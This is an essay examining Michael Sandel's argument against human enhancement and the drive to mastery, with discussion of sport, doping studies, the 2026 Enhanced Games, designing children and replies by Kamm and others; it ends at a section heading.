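# Michael Sandel's critique of the drive to mastery, applied to human enhancement and AI

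## Sandel's case against enhancement and how it arose

Michael Sandel is an American political philosopher who teaches at Harvard. Since 2002 he has argued that there is something wrong with using drugs or genetic technology to make healthy people stronger, cleverer or taller, and that the usual complaints about danger, unfairness and lost freedom do not identify the problem. He objects to the attitude behind enhancement, which he calls the drive to mastery. This is the wish to bring nature, including human nature, wholly under our will. He thinks it makes people forget how far their talents are unearned, and that a society which forgot this would become less humble, quicker to blame and less willing to look after its unlucky members.

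In this debate, enhancement means using technology to raise a capacity beyond what health requires. Therapy means curing, preventing or repairing illness or injury. Sandel accepts therapy, and his case depends on a moral difference between the two.

### Three versions of one argument

Sandel came to bioethics more or less by accident. *Michael J. Sandel, PhD*, his profile from the President's Council on Bioethics, lists two books of political theory, *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982) and *Democracy's Discontent* (1996). President George W. Bush's administration invited him to join the Council, an advisory body with eighteen original members, according to Meilaender (2010), who was one of them. Sandel (2009) said in *Genetics and Morals*, his BBC Reith Lecture, that the invitation surprised him because he thought the administration knew he was not one of the president's keenest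 supporters. He served for about four years and ended up in the minority that favoured research on embryonic stem cells made by cloning, the Council's most contested question.

The President's Council on Bioethics first discussed therapy and enhancement in April 2002 (*Session 5*, 2002). On 12 December its members debated *What's Wrong with Enhancement*, a short paper that Sandel had written for them. It already contained the core of his position: the drive to mastery, the idea that talents are gifts, and the charge of hubris. He ended by suggesting that modern people may have to choose between shaking off their unease about enhancement and giving up the picture, held since the seventeenth century, of nature as a machine with no meaning of its own.

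The Council then published its own report, *Beyond Therapy*, in 2003, with a different emphasis from Sandel's. Meilaender compares the two in *Biotech Enhancement and the History of Redemption*, published in The New Atlantis. In his reading, the report's main concern is that enhanced people's actions would be less fully their own. Sandel's worry is nearly the reverse. Meilaender also notes that almost all of Sandel's illustrations came out of the Council's meetings.

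Sandel (2004) reached a much larger public with the second version, *The Case Against Perfection*, published in the April issue of *The Atlantic Monthly*. The essay kept the core of the Council paper and added four worked examples, a long discussion of eugenics, and an account of what people would lose if they stopped seeing talents as gifts. Meanwhile, Sandel was teaching a Harvard course on ethics and biotechnology with the stem-cell biologist Douglas Melton, and Ostrer (2007) describes the book that followed as an offshoot of that course.

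Harvard University Press published the book in 2007 under the same title as the essay. Sandel (2007), in *The Case Against Perfection*, keeps the essay's thesis that the flaw in the pursuit of perfection goes beyond safety and fairness. He mainly adds a chapter on athletes, another on parents, an epilogue defending stem-cell research, and a new opening case about a deaf couple who wanted a deaf child and chose a sperm donor with five generations of deafness in his family. He also adds a political argument near the end, which Baer quotes in a review also titled *The Case Against Perfection*. Sandel argues that people who re-engineer themselves to fit a competitive world stop asking whether the world ought to change instead, and he calls this the "deepest form of disempowerment". After the debate about genes, he returned to the theme of unearned talent in *The Tyranny of Merit*, as Theos (2020)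 notes.

### Four examples

Sandel builds his case on technologies that laboratories or clinics were already working on in 2004. Doctors developed each one to treat or prevent disease, but it turns out to work on healthy people as well.

H. Lee Sweeney's group at the University of Pennsylvania developed a synthetic gene that prevented and even reversed age-related muscle wasting when injected into the muscle cells of mice. Such a therapy would be welcome for muscular dystrophy, but the gene also strengthened healthy muscle, which had attracted the interest of athletes.

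The boundary between therapy and enhancement is less clear for memory. Researchers had bred mice with extra copies of a memory-related gene, which learned faster and remembered longer, and companies were looking for drugs that would do something similar for people. A drug for Alzheimer's disease would be therapy, while one for a lawyer cramming for a trial would be enhancement. Sandel concedes that treating the ordinary forgetfulness of people over fifty would straddle the line, because it cures no disease but restores something the person used to have.

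Doctors were already prescribing growth hormone to make healthy children taller. They had been able to give it since the 1980s to children whose bodies produce too little of it, but by 1996 children with no medical problem accounted for 40 percent of prescriptions. The drug company Eli Lilly then persuaded the US Food and Drug Administration to approve its hormone for healthy children whose projected adult height was in the bottom one percent, which meant under five feet three inches for boys and four feet eleven for girls. Sandel asks why, if a child no longer needs a hormone deficiency to qualify, only the very shortest should get the drug, and not also a boy of average height who wants to make the basketball team.

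His last example is choosing a child's sex. A clinic in Fairfax, Virginia, offered to sort sperm before conception by DNA content, since sperm that produce girls carry more DNA than sperm that produce boys. The US Department of Agriculture had developed the technique for breeding cattle. In a talk launching the essay, preserved in Pew Research Center's *The Pursuit of Perfection*, Sandel put the success rate at 81 percent for girls and 76 percent for boys. This example matters most to the structure of the argument because the clinic had designed its rules to meet the standard objections in advance.

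### Why the usual objections fall short

Sandel treats every familiar objection in much the same way, by supposing that the problem it points to has been solved and asking whether the unease goes away.

In the Council paper, Sandel calls safety the "least controversial and least interesting objection" to enhancement. Steroids do harm people. But if gene therapy for muscles carried no more risk than a hard training programme, anyone who still hesitated to see it in sport would have a reason other than safety.

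The fairness objection looks stronger, especially in sport, where a genetically altered athlete would seem to have an illegitimate edge. Sandel replies that some athletes have always had better genes than others, and nobody thinks this makes competition unfair. If enhancement were safe and open to all, the differences it produced would be no less fair than natural ones.

Sandel takes seriously the worry that only the rich could afford enhancement, including the possibility that enhanced and unenhanced people would one day become something like separate subspecies. But he thinks the debate should start with whether enhancement is desirable, which equal access would not settle. A government worried about short children from poor families could subsidise growth hormone for them. It could even tax families who buy extra height and compensate everyone who ends up relatively shorter, which would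 answer the complaint that height enhancement is an arms race nobody wins. We would still have to ask whether we want a society in which parents feel they must spend a fortune to make healthy children a little taller.

The sex-selection clinic lets him clear away two more objections. Many people oppose embryo screening because it discards embryos, but sorting sperm discards none. Others point to discrimination against girls, and to the skewed sex ratios in China and parts of India. The clinic's rules ruled that out, since it accepted only couples who already had more children of one sex and wanted the other, and it would not let anyone choose the sex of a firstborn. Sandel finds that something still troubles him. (He expects that it will trouble many readers too, and the argument leans on their sharing the reaction.)

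The remaining objection, which comes most naturally to liberals, is that parents who pick a child's genes violate the child's autonomy by taking away her right to an open future. Sandel rejects this objection for two reasons. First, it wrongly assumes that a child would be free to choose her own traits if her parents didn't design her. No child chooses her genes, and a child who isn't designed is "at the mercy of the genetic lottery". Second, the objection doesn't apply to adults who enhance themselves. Somebody who freely takes a gene therapy to lift heavier weights violates no one's autonomy, yet many people are uneasy about that too.

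He adds that free choice doesn't make eugenics acceptable. Eugenics is the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children and which children they have. Several liberal philosophers had proposed a voluntary version, in which parents rather than the state would decide. Sandel thinks coercion was only part of what was wrong with the old eugenics. In the Reith Lecture he tests this with the example of Singapore in the 1980s, where the government offered poor women without a high-school education $4,000 towards an apartment if they agreed to be sterilised. The government forced nobody, but he expects his listeners to find the policy objectionable anyway.

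One more objection survives these tests, and Sandel argues with it at greatest length. This is the objection that enhancement makes an achievement less the person's own, known as the erosion of agency. An athlete who hits seventy home runs on steroids has achieved less than one who does it by training, and the admiration shifts, in Sandel's phrase, "from the player to his pharmacist". Sandel thinks the objection has considerable merit. His extreme example, in the Council paper, is a batter with implanted computer chips who never misses, and whose home runs really belong to the inventor of the chips. But he thinks the deeper danger is what he calls hyperagency, too much control over what used to be given.

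In the Council paper, Sandel gives an argument for this order of importance that he dropped from the *Atlantic* essay. Suppose engineers altered a gene so that hens no longer wanted to roam and sat contentedly in their cages, or bred pigs without snouts and tails, and the animals suffered no more than before, or even less. The objection that enhancement takes away credit for achievements could not apply to these animals. So if the changes still bother us, Sandel says, the reason must have to do with the people who made them.

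### The argument in steps

His positive argument runs as follows.

1. Enhancement expresses a drive to mastery. People who enhance themselves or their children are trying to remake human nature to suit their purposes and satisfy their desires.

2. The drive to mastery hides the giftedness of talents. Giftedness here has nothing to do with high ability. It is the fact that a person's talents are not wholly his or her own doing, however hard he or she worked to develop them. It goes with a further thought, that not everything in the world is open to any use we like. What takes its place is willfulness, the attitude that success should depend on will and striving alone.

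3. Humility weakens as a result. Parents are Sandel's main case: they care enormously about children whose traits they did not pick, and so they learn what the theologian William F. May, a colleague on the Council, called "openness to the unbidden", a readiness to accept what comes without being chosen. Parents who specified their children's traits would not learn it.

4. Responsibility grows until it becomes a burden. The more people can choose their traits and their children's, the less they can put down to chance, and they become answerable even for having chosen nothing.

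5. Solidarity, the willingness to share risks and rewards with others because one's own fortune could have been different, wears away. Successful people who know that they were lucky in the genetic lottery have a reason to share what they earn. People who believe that they made themselves have much less of one.

When Sandel says that enhancement expresses a drive to mastery and hides giftedness, he is interpreting what people do and how they see themselves when they do it. His claims about humility, responsibility and solidarity are predictions about what would happen if enhancement became routine, and he admits that the one about solidarity is "more speculative" than the familiar fear that insurers will misuse genetic data. A religious believer, he says, can readily explain that denying that talents are gifts is wrong because it confuses our role with God's. He uses the three predictions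 to explain to everyone else what they stand to lose.

### What Sandel accepts

Sandel objects to the attitude behind enhancement. In both the paper and the essay, he writes that the moral problem with enhancement lies "less in the perfection it seeks than in ...". He is not defending nature as such. When Goldstein (2007) asked him in the interview *Michael Sandel* where he drew the line, he said at health. He pointed out that malaria and polio are natural too, and that a rule against ever tampering with nature would disable medicine. Restoring health also has an end point, whereas seeking a competitive edge for one's children has none, because other parents will always be seeking one too.

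Sandel does not object to effort or training. He thinks athletes and artists ought to cultivate their talents, and parents have a duty to help their children develop theirs. But he argues that low-tech methods can show the same drive to mastery as genetic enhancement. His examples include pushy parents who rely on tutors and tennis camps, and a football team that bulks its linemen up to 400 pounds on cheeseburgers.

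At the President's Council on Bioethics' *Session 4* (2002), the December debate on Sandel's paper, the columnist Charles Krauthammer asked whether his argument would undermine the whole scientific enterprise. Sandel said that he was "not against improvement", and that people may, and sometimes must, repair the world they are given. He wanted the given to carry some weight because he thought the culture had swung too far towards control. When Meilaender asked how anyone could tell a good intervention from a bad one, Sandel replied that no useful general criterion exists and that people have to judge case by case. He gave the example of Ritalin, a stimulant prescribed for attention disorders. Some restless children should have it, he said, but a school that turns to it too quickly may never find out that a boy's troublesome energy was one of his gifts.

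Sandel has said less about the law. He told Goldstein that the book was about the moral arguments, not about what to ban. After the Reith Lecture, the science writer Matt Ridley asked him who would sit on the committee that decides whether a mother of two boys may choose a girl. Sandel answered that citizens should settle such questions democratically, through Parliament or perhaps a commission, and that he did not want to leave them to the market.

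## Effort and natural talent in what we admire

Sandel uses sport, where people care a great deal about who deserves credit for an achievement, to work out what is right and wrong in the worry that enhancement erodes agency.

### The pharmacist and the inventor

The worry about enhancement starts from the ordinary idea that we praise and blame people for what they do by their own efforts. So if steroids account for part of an athlete's performance, some of the credit seems to go to whoever supplied them.

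Sandel presents this in his Council paper as a matter of degree. The more an athlete relies on the drug, the less the performance counts as his, and the batter with implanted chips is the limiting case. The chips perfect the angle and timing of his swing. By then, Sandel says, the batter is no longer an agent at all, which leaves only the inventor to admire. More than baseball is at stake here, because a society that saw people's actions as the output of drugs and devices would find it hard to go on believing in freedom and responsibility. (People now have a milder version of the same doubt about work done with an AI assistant.)

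The step from training to chips is less gradual than it looks, though. Athletes already depend on coaches, dieticians and sports scientists, and nobody thinks that admiration passes from the runner to the coach. Demas (2026) criticises drug-permitting sport in *Watching risk*, but lists among the serious arguments for it that drugs merely extend methods such as altitude training and biomedical monitoring. A defender of the agency objection can answer that a coach's advice does nothing until the athlete understands it and acts on it, while a drug bypasses understanding. That is plainly true of the chips but only half true of steroids, which do the most for people who also train hard. So the objection is strongest against the chips, which are imaginary, and a good deal weaker against the drugs that athletes use.

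Sandel ranks the worry that enhancement undermines effort second for a different reason: he thinks it mistakes the athlete's state of mind. Someone who takes a drug to hit more home runs wants to succeed so badly that he will remake his body to do it. In the *Atlantic* essay, Sandel calls enhancement "a kind of high-tech striving", the far end of an ethic that prizes effort and will above everything else. Yuval Levin, who had worked on the Council's staff, summed up Sandel's view in his New York Sun review, *The Hubris of Genetic Enhancement*, as being that enhancement threatens nature more than effort.

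The two diagnoses differ sharply on an example that isn't Sandel's. Imagine a drug whose only effect is to let an athlete recover overnight, so that she can train twice as long. Someone who worries about effort has little reason to object, because the athlete now works harder than anyone. On Sandel's account, the drug looks worse than most, because it lets her keep striving past a limit her body used to set.

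### Rose, DiMaggio and Jordan

Sandel compares two baseball players to show that gifts matter to us as well as effort. He describes Pete Rose, who made more hits than anyone else in major-league history, as a man without great natural gifts who succeeded through grit. Joe DiMaggio, the New York Yankees' centre fielder, had the gifts and made the game look easy. We admire both, and Sandel asks which player would disappoint us more if we learned that both had taken performance-enhancing drugs.

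Sandel expects some people to object that the drug is a shortcut around effort. He disagrees because "striving is not the point of sports; excellence is", and he thinks excelling partly means displaying gifts that the athlete did nothing to earn. In his view, this embarrasses democratic societies. They want success to be earned, so they exaggerate the role of effort. As evidence, he cites American television coverage of the Olympics, which he thinks dwells less on the athletes' feats than on the injuries and hard childhoods they overcame.

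Sandel then points out that nobody believes a mediocre basketball player who trains even harder than Michael Jordan deserves more acclaim or a bigger contract. This is true, and it shows that effort alone doesn't earn acclaim, but it doesn't show that we admire natural gifts. Jordan was also much better at basketball, so we could just as easily explain our preference for him by saying that we admire results, wherever they come from. To find out whether people admire gifts as such, we would have to hold the result fixed and change only its source.

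The DiMaggio example has a different difficulty. If a drugged DiMaggio really would be the greater disappointment, the most likely reason is that the grace we admired turned out not to be his, which sounds much like the agency objection that Sandel ranks second. Sandel can't reply that the undrugged DiMaggio earned his grace, because he thinks nobody earns such things. On his view, both versions of DiMaggio have an excellence they don't deserve, and the difference is that one of them set out to get it. That is consistent with Sandel's main thesis, which concerns attitudes, but the example relies on that thesis and does little to support it.

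### Experiments with naturals and strivers

In *Naturals and strivers*, Tsay and Banaji (2011) ran more or less the comparison that the Jordan example lacks. They gave 103 professional or conservatory-trained musicians profiles of two pianists with equal achievements. The profiles differed in three sentences, which hinted at early innate ability in one pianist (the "natural") and early motivation and perseverance in the other (the "striver"). After each profile, the musicians heard a twenty-second clip of Stravinsky. Both clips came from the same recording by the same pianist.

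When asked directly, the musicians valued training more than innate ability (7.83 against 7.08 on a nine-point scale). But they rated the natural as more talented (7.23 against 6.86), more likely to succeed and more worth hiring. They rated the striver higher only on the ability to overcome obstacles.

The second experiment, with 184 people, added novices, who had little or no musical experience. Experts again rated the natural's achievement higher (7.02 against 6.39), while novices saw no difference. In the third, 549 people each judged only one pianist, so nobody could compare the two. Experts liked the performance more when they believed a natural was playing (6.16 against 5.50), and novices again showed no preference.

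This fits Sandel's suspicion rather well. People who have spent their lives practising say that practice matters most, then favour the person who seems to have needed less of it, and Sandel might add that this preference embarrasses them.

There are reasons to be careful, however. The differences are small, between a quarter and two-thirds of a point, and some only just reach statistical significance. It isn't surprising that musicians rate someone as more talented after reading that she is a natural, since that is close to repeating what they were told. Participants in the third experiment also thought that the natural had more room to improve, which may explain some of the preference, although Tsay and Banaji point out that it wouldn't explain why experts preferred the clip itself. The studies also found the bias in experts, and most people who admire athletes are not experts.

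Later work, much of it involving Tsay, has mostly looked at new fields or age groups and has not repeated the test on musicians. In one study, she gave people a profile of an entrepreneur and a one-minute recording of a business pitch. Behavioral Scientist's *People Favor Naturals Over Strivers* reports that everyone heard the same recording and only the backstory changed. Participants again favored the natural. Tsay also estimated that experts would give up about four and a half years of leadership experience, 28 IQ points and $39,143 in accrued capital to back a natural, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Prefer Hiring “Naturals” Over Hardworking “Strivers”*.

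The evidence from children conflicts. Tsay and colleagues tested 306 Chinese children, with an average age of six, and 352 adults. According to the abstract, quoted in The Milsource's *Talent or hard work?* (2023), the children thought naturally talented people were both more competent and warmer than hard workers with the same achievements, while adults thought they were more competent but not warmer. Wisconsin School of Business' *New research highlights early bias toward talented naturals over hard workers* adds that children as young as five thought naturally talented people were better to learn from.

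Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *The development and predictors of a preference for strivers over naturals*, found the reverse in three preregistered studies with 221 children aged four to nine in the United States and China. From the age of seven, the children preferred people who work really hard to people who are really smart. The effect was modest, explaining between 3 and 11 percent of the variation. The findings may differ partly because the children Tsay studied judged people of equal achievement, while those in Yang and colleagues' studies could be influenced by their expectations about results. Children who expected hard workers to be more successful liked them more.

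Together, the experiments make it hard to argue that people admire only effort. They don't show that people admire gifts more than effort. They also don't show that people object to drugs because they admire gifts, since the studies didn't involve drug use. A researcher could test Sandel's question about Rose and DiMaggio directly by adding a sentence about steroids to each profile and seeing whose ratings fell further.

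Even a clear result wouldn't settle the moral question of whether the preference for naturals is a mistake. Tsay and Banaji call it a bias because it leads experts to pick the worse candidate. Sandel treats much the same preference as an insight that a society obsessed with merit has tried to suppress.

### Does excellence display gifts?

Sandel says genetically altered athletes corrupt sport as "a human activity that honors the cultivation and display of natural talents". This claim is open to at least three objections.

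The philosopher Harry Brighouse, in a sympathetic post on Sandel's book, observes that although developing our talents is up to us, even that depends partly on how our parents raised us and on the norms around us. If so, Rose's grit is also partly a gift. Sandel could welcome this, because it leaves successful people even less to take credit for. But it undermines his contrast between Rose and DiMaggio. The two players would then differ in which gifts they had, and a drug that made someone more determined would tamper with the given just as much as a drug that made him more graceful.

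It also matters what a drug does to the ranking of talents. According to Demas, the Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu argues that enhancement can compensate for the genetic lottery and so make sport fairer. Whether it does depends on who gains most. Suppose two equally hard-working sprinters run 100 metres in 10.0 and 10.4 seconds, and the gap is due entirely to natural talent. If a drug takes a tenth of a second off both times, the more gifted runner wins by the same margin. The race still displays the difference in their gifts, so Sandel could not complain that the drug corrupts competition and would have to object to the athletes' attitude instead. If the drug takes half a second off the slower runner's time and a tenth off the faster one's, both run 9.9 and training will decide the next race. Sandel's complaint about corrupted competition has force in this case, but the drug has also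 made effort count for more, which people who admire strivers ought to like.

Finally, a sport's rules determine which natural advantages count and which aids are allowed. Weightlifting sorts competitors by body weight, which removes much of the advantage of being naturally large, but sprinting makes no similar allowance for short legs. Swimming's governing body bans certain polyurethane suits because they make swimmers faster. Someone could therefore say that a sport permitting drugs is just a different sport. Sandel needs to reply that some rules serve the point of a sport better than others. This is plausible, and most fans would agree, but it means that the argument about drugs has to be made sport by sport and can't rest on a general truth about excellence.

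### The Enhanced Games

Surveys about doping can't separate these questions well, because doping breaks the rules. *Research in the “Games Bubble”* surveyed 402 athletes, support staff and others at the 2025 Asian Winter Games in Harbin. Of these, 69.2 percent said that deliberately using prohibited substances to improve performance was morally unacceptable under any circumstances, and athletes answered much as the other groups did. But people may say this because they object to cheating or to the health risks, without having any view about natural gifts.

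On 24 May 2026 the Enhanced Games in Las Vegas allowed athletes in swimming, sprinting and weightlifting to take performance-enhancing drugs under medical supervision. The Australian entrepreneur Aron D'Souza founded the venture in 2023. *Enhanced Games*, an article in The Conversation by a group of French doping researchers, traces its inspiration to Savulescu's argument that legal doping would make sport fairer and athletes healthier. According to Muller (2026), in *Enhanced Games*, the organisers said that 38 of the 42 competitors had doped, using substances that included testosterone and other steroids. Winners received $250,000, and anyone who beat a world record received another $1 million.

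Only one person broke a world record at the Enhanced Games. Kristian Gkolomeev, a Greek swimmer who had never won a medal in four Olympics, swam the 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds faster than the record Cameron McEvoy had set in March. Three of the other winners said they had taken no drugs. One of them, the American sprinter Fred Kerley, had predicted that Usain Bolt's 100-metre record of 9.58 seconds would be "destroyed". He won in 9.97, which would have put him last in the 2024 Olympic final. Tristan Evelyn, who also said she had taken no drugs, won the women's 100 metres in 11.25 seconds. Mata (2026) noted in *Enhanced Games 2026* that this time would not have got her through the heats at the 2025 world championships.

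Azevedo, Coutinho and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced but not superior*, compared each performance with the athlete's previous personal best. For the athletes who took drugs, the results were:

| Sport | Valid performances | New personal bests | Average change from previous best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming | 32 | 15 | −0.20% |
| Sprinting | 11 | 0 | −5.94% |
| Weightlifting | 17 | 4 | −5.85% |
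| All | 60 | 19 | −2.86% |

One athlete who claimed to be drug-free set two more personal bests. The few performances by drug-free athletes averaged about 1 percent below their previous bests, while the enhanced athletes fell further short of theirs.

None of this shows that the drugs don't work. Most of the competitors were past their prime, and on average the enhanced athletes had set their previous bests six or seven years earlier. The researchers had no comparison group of the same age and no information on doses, and they had to take the athletes' word for who was clean. The results do show that drugs didn't turn very good athletes into the best in the world. The enhanced athletes' personal bests before the event were about 6 percent short of the world records, and their performances in Las Vegas were about 9 percent short.

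Twelve of the enhanced athletes beat their old personal bests, by about 3 percent, while the other enhanced performances fell short by 5.6 percent. The drugs may have suited some bodies better than others. If they did, and if the difference is partly inherited, success in a sport that permits drugs would depend partly on genetic luck in how athletes respond to them. A winner would still be displaying a gift, though an unusual one. The data can't establish this, because the athletes who improved had also set their earlier bests more recently, which could explain the difference.

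Critics objected for different reasons. World Aquatics, the swimming federation, called the event a "circus, built on short-cuts", a complaint about effort, which Sandel thinks misses the point. Frodyma (2026), in *Ariarne Titmus on Enhanced Games*, reported that Titmus, the Australian Olympic champion, joked that the athletes might as well "put fins on". This is closer to the worry about the pharmacist, with equipment in the pharmacist's place. People do race in fins, in a separate sport called finswimming, without being criticized for it, which gives some support to the view that the rules decide what is acceptable. A commentary from Bangor University (2026) attributed the appeal of the Olympics to athletes "competing purely on talent and training", and so valued both halves of Sandel's contrast. It conceded that this picture may be a fiction, but suggested that the fiction makes the results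 matter.

The objection closest to Sandel's came from the swimming press. In *Behind All The Narcissism And Histrionics*, Blacker (2026) complained that the event was hollow and had never really been about sport. D'Souza had talked like one of Sandel's examples, promising to "redefine human limits". The athletes' aims sounded more ordinary. Gkolomeev said the prize money would change his life, and the British swimmer Ben Proud, who missed a record by 0.05 seconds, said everyone had come for records.

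It is hard to say how much the public admired the Enhanced Games. The company said that around 250,000 people watched live, according to Front Office Sports' *Clean Athletes Stole the Show at the Enhanced Games* (2026). *We watched the first Enhanced Games live in Las Vegas* (Dowling and Thurston, 2026) describes an invited audience made up largely of influencers, content creators and potential investors, and an atmosphere that sometimes fell flat. Online, people mostly enjoyed the fact that clean athletes had beaten enhanced ones. They may have enjoyed it because they admire effort, because they admire natural talent, or just because they like to see a boastful company embarrassed.

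The event was also a poor match for Sandel's thought experiment, which asks us to suppose that enhancement is safe. Health experts had warned that some of the substances could shorten athletes' lives, so concern about safety could explain people's unease. The one record was also hard to interpret. In *Not so fast*, an essay that disagrees with critics of the Games, Ashenden describes their argument that enhancers hide whether talent or the drug produced a result. Gkolomeev had taken drugs and was wearing a suit that official competitions ban, and he had already swum a comparable time at a demonstration the year before. His margin over McEvoy, who had neither drugs nor suit, was about a third of one percent, and nobody can say how much of it came from his own ability, the drugs or the suit.

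## The drive to mastery and the parent who designs a child

Sandel treats parents who choose a child's traits as the central case of the drive to mastery. Unlike an athlete who takes a drug, these parents are trying to control someone else's body. The damage is also hardest to identify in this case, because the child may grow up healthy, happy and free to do as she likes.

### Accepting and transforming love

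Sandel observes that we choose our friends and spouses at least partly for qualities we find attractive, but we don't choose our children and can't predict how they will turn out. He thinks parental love doesn't depend on the talents a child happens to have. For him, appreciating children as gifts means accepting them as they come, not treating them as objects of design or "instruments of our ambition".

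Sandel thinks parents should shape their children as well as accept them, and he draws on William F. May's distinction between two kinds of parental love. Accepting love affirms the child as she is. Transforming love seeks her well-being, and so tries to change her, for instance by making her practise the piano or finish her homework. May thinks each kind corrects the excesses of the other. Accepting love by itself "slides into indulgence and finally neglect", while a parent who shows only transforming love badgers the child and ends up rejecting her. May sees the same two impulses in science, since scientists study and savour the world (beholding) and also remake it (molding). Sandel objects that enhancement pursues molding at the expense of beholding.

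May was in the audience when Sandel presented the essay in Washington in 2004. According to Pew Research Center's transcript, May said he thought American life leaned towards control partly because so many families had immigrated to give their children a better future, and then expected the children to surpass them. He admitted that the two-sided view is always difficult to put into practice. This is a limitation, because the distinction implies that parents should strike a balance but gives them no way of knowing when they have lost it.

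Suppose two parents pick an embryo for musical ability, and their daughter turns out to be musical, enjoys it, and knows she may give it up. Sandel would still object to "the hubris of the designing parents". Even if this hubris never made them tyrants, he argues, it would disfigure their relation to the child and deprive them of the humility that comes from loving someone they did not design.

Sandel objects to the parents' attitude, so his argument doesn't depend on the child having a complaint. This gives him an advantage over critics who say that design harms the child. The musical girl can't complain that her parents' choice of embryo left her worse off, because if they had picked a different one, she wouldn't exist.

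### Tutors, tennis camps and genes

Many parents already spend heavily to give their children advantages. If private tutors and ballet lessons are permissible, and even admirable, why not a safe genetic technology that does the same job? Lee Silver, the Princeton molecular biologist who replied to Sandel at the Washington event, said that some children inherit, by chance, genes that help them compete. Since the playing field was never level, he saw no secular reason to stop other parents from giving their children the same genes.

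Sandel grants the similarity and, as with the football linemen, sees it as a reason to object to the low-tech child-rearing, which he calls hyperparenting. At the Washington event he mentioned Richard Williams, who reportedly planned the tennis careers of his daughters Venus and Serena before they were born, and a Manhattan firm that charged $32,995 for two years of help with college admissions. He also described a Wall Street analyst who allegedly raised his rating of a company's stock to get his two-year-old twins into a prestigious nursery school.

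Stimulants such as Ritalin fit the same pattern. In the essay, Sandel contrasts them with the drugs of the 1960s, which people took to disengage. Students take Ritalin to work harder, which he calls "a bid for compliance" with a competitive society's demand for performance.

Sandel's answer is consistent, but it leaves him open to a challenge. He objects to an excess of transforming love, which implies that there is a right amount, and most people think that some tutoring falls within it. They could reasonably ask why a modest genetic advantage shouldn't too. Sandel says only that genetic manipulation differs less from low-tech pressure than it seems, which doesn't answer the question.

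A defender of Sandel could offer a better reason for distinguishing raising a child from selecting an embryo. Parents who give their daughter piano lessons may find out that she has a good ear but no patience, or that she would rather play football, and sensible parents adjust. They can mold and behold her at the same time because she is already there and responds to what they do. Parents looking at embryos have only a list of scores to respond to.

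Frances Kamm, a philosopher then also at Harvard, uses the same fact against Sandel. She distinguishes changes made before a child exists from those made afterwards, and argues that the earlier changes can't show a lack of love for the child because there is nobody yet to love. She seems right that choosing an embryo insults no one. But Sandel also worries about the parents' attitude after the child is born, when they can compare her with the traits they chose.

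"Hubris" may also be the wrong word. Silver told the audience that he had put his own daughter through a $1,000 test-preparation course because most other parents were doing it, and that he disliked where the competition was heading. Parents like him fear that their children will fall behind, and it is strange to call that fear a wish to master nature. Sandel partly recognizes this, since he describes hyperparenting as anxious and blames the demand for performance. His diagnosis seems to fit the culture that produces the pressure better than it fits many of the parents who give in to it.

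### Eugenics without the state

Sandel says hyperparenting comes "disturbingly close to eugenics". Besides the Singapore case, his examples of eugenics without coercion come from the market. One is an advertisement in Ivy League student newspapers that offered $50,000 for an egg from a woman who was athletic, was at least five feet ten, and had scored 1400 or more on the SAT.

Sandel also compares two sperm banks. Robert Graham opened the Repository for Germinal Choice in 1980 to improve humanity's "germ plasm". He wanted sperm from Nobel laureates but had trouble persuading them, so he settled for promising young scientists. California Cryobank is an ordinary business whose co-founder, Cappy Rothman, despised Graham's ideas. Yet it accepted fewer than five percent of the men who applied, and its ideal donor was six feet tall with blond hair, brown eyes, dimples and a college degree. Rothman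 said he would have supplied high school dropouts if customers had wanted them. Sandel thinks anyone troubled by Graham's bank should be equally troubled by Rothman's, because both make children into products of deliberate design.

Philosophers who defend voluntary eugenics think it differs from the old kind. Nicholas Agar holds that the state's neutrality about which children are best separates liberal eugenics from the earlier programmes. Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler argue that the old programmes were wrong because their burdens fell on the weak and the poor, and that a fair programme might avoid this. Robert Nozick imagined a "genetic supermarket" and thought its great virtue was that nobody would decide centrally what future people should be like.

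These replies are stronger than Sandel allows. Sterilising people against their will did them a terrible injury, and buying sperm from a catalogue injures nobody in that way, so "equally troubled" is too strong. Sandel's comparison does show that some unease remains after the coercion has gone. The sperm bank also raises a problem for Nozick that Sandel doesn't mention, because Rothman's customers mostly asked for the same kind of man even though they were free to choose.

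### Bad motives and permissible acts

Kamm made the best-known reply to Sandel in *Is There a Problem with Enhancement?* (2005). In the abstract of a longer version, *What Is and Is Not Wrong with Enhancement?* (2006), Kamm separates two questions that Sandel conflates: whether the desire for mastery really motivates enhancement, and whether such a desire could make enhancement impermissible. *Looking for the Kernel of Truth in Sandel’s The Case Against Perfection* (Kurtulmuş, 2018) explains that the 2005 argument considers three forms of this desire.

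Someone may want mastery only as a means. A mother who wants to control her child's genes so that the child can enjoy mathematics cares about the child and about mathematics. She affirms both, despite Sandel's warning that mastery leaves us with nothing to affirm "outside our own will".

Someone may also want mastery for its own sake, as one aim among several. This is compatible with welcoming what comes unasked. (A gardener can love getting difficult plants to grow and still be pleased by a wildflower.)

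Finally, a person may aim only at mastery. Kamm imagines a scientist who seeks a cure for congenital blindness purely because he wants to dominate nature. We might not admire him, but it would be absurd to say that he must stop. So even the worst form of the drive to mastery doesn't make the act wrong.

Sandel replied in his 2007 book. According to Kurtulmuş, he denied claiming that people who enhance "are necessarily motivated by a desire for mastery", or that this motive is a sin that no good result could outweigh. He objected to enhancement as a "habit of mind and way of being". He thought it put at risk the goods that certain practices carry, such as unconditional love in parenting, and he argued that altering ourselves to fit the world is a form of disempowerment.

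Kurtulmuş isn't persuaded by the first point, because anyone who defines harm broadly enough can count damage to parental love as a harm. He finds the second more convincing. A person who was ready to revise every aim and attachment to suit circumstances would hardly have an identity, so we have reason to refuse some changes to ourselves. But he concedes that this argument doesn't apply to future generations, because it assumes people who already have identities to lose. So Sandel's case against parents choosing embryos rests on the damage to parenting.

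Kamm's example of the scientist who cures blindness shows that a bad motive doesn't always make an act wrong, but it leaves open whether the motive might matter more when the benefit is two extra inches of height. Curing blindness is therapy, which Sandel accepts, and it does so much good that almost no motive could count against it.

Still, Sandel's reply concedes a good deal, because he now has to accept that a couple may be right when they say they feel no urge to master anything. He can only predict that if choosing traits became routine, parents in general would come to see their children differently. He had taken much the same position earlier in Washington, when the moderator, E. J. Dionne, asked how his view differed from older objections to medicine. Sandel answered that he would have to show that routine design undermined goods that child-rearing now has. He has given reasons to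 expect this, but those reasons need evidence about parents, and he offers none.

### The duty to choose the best child

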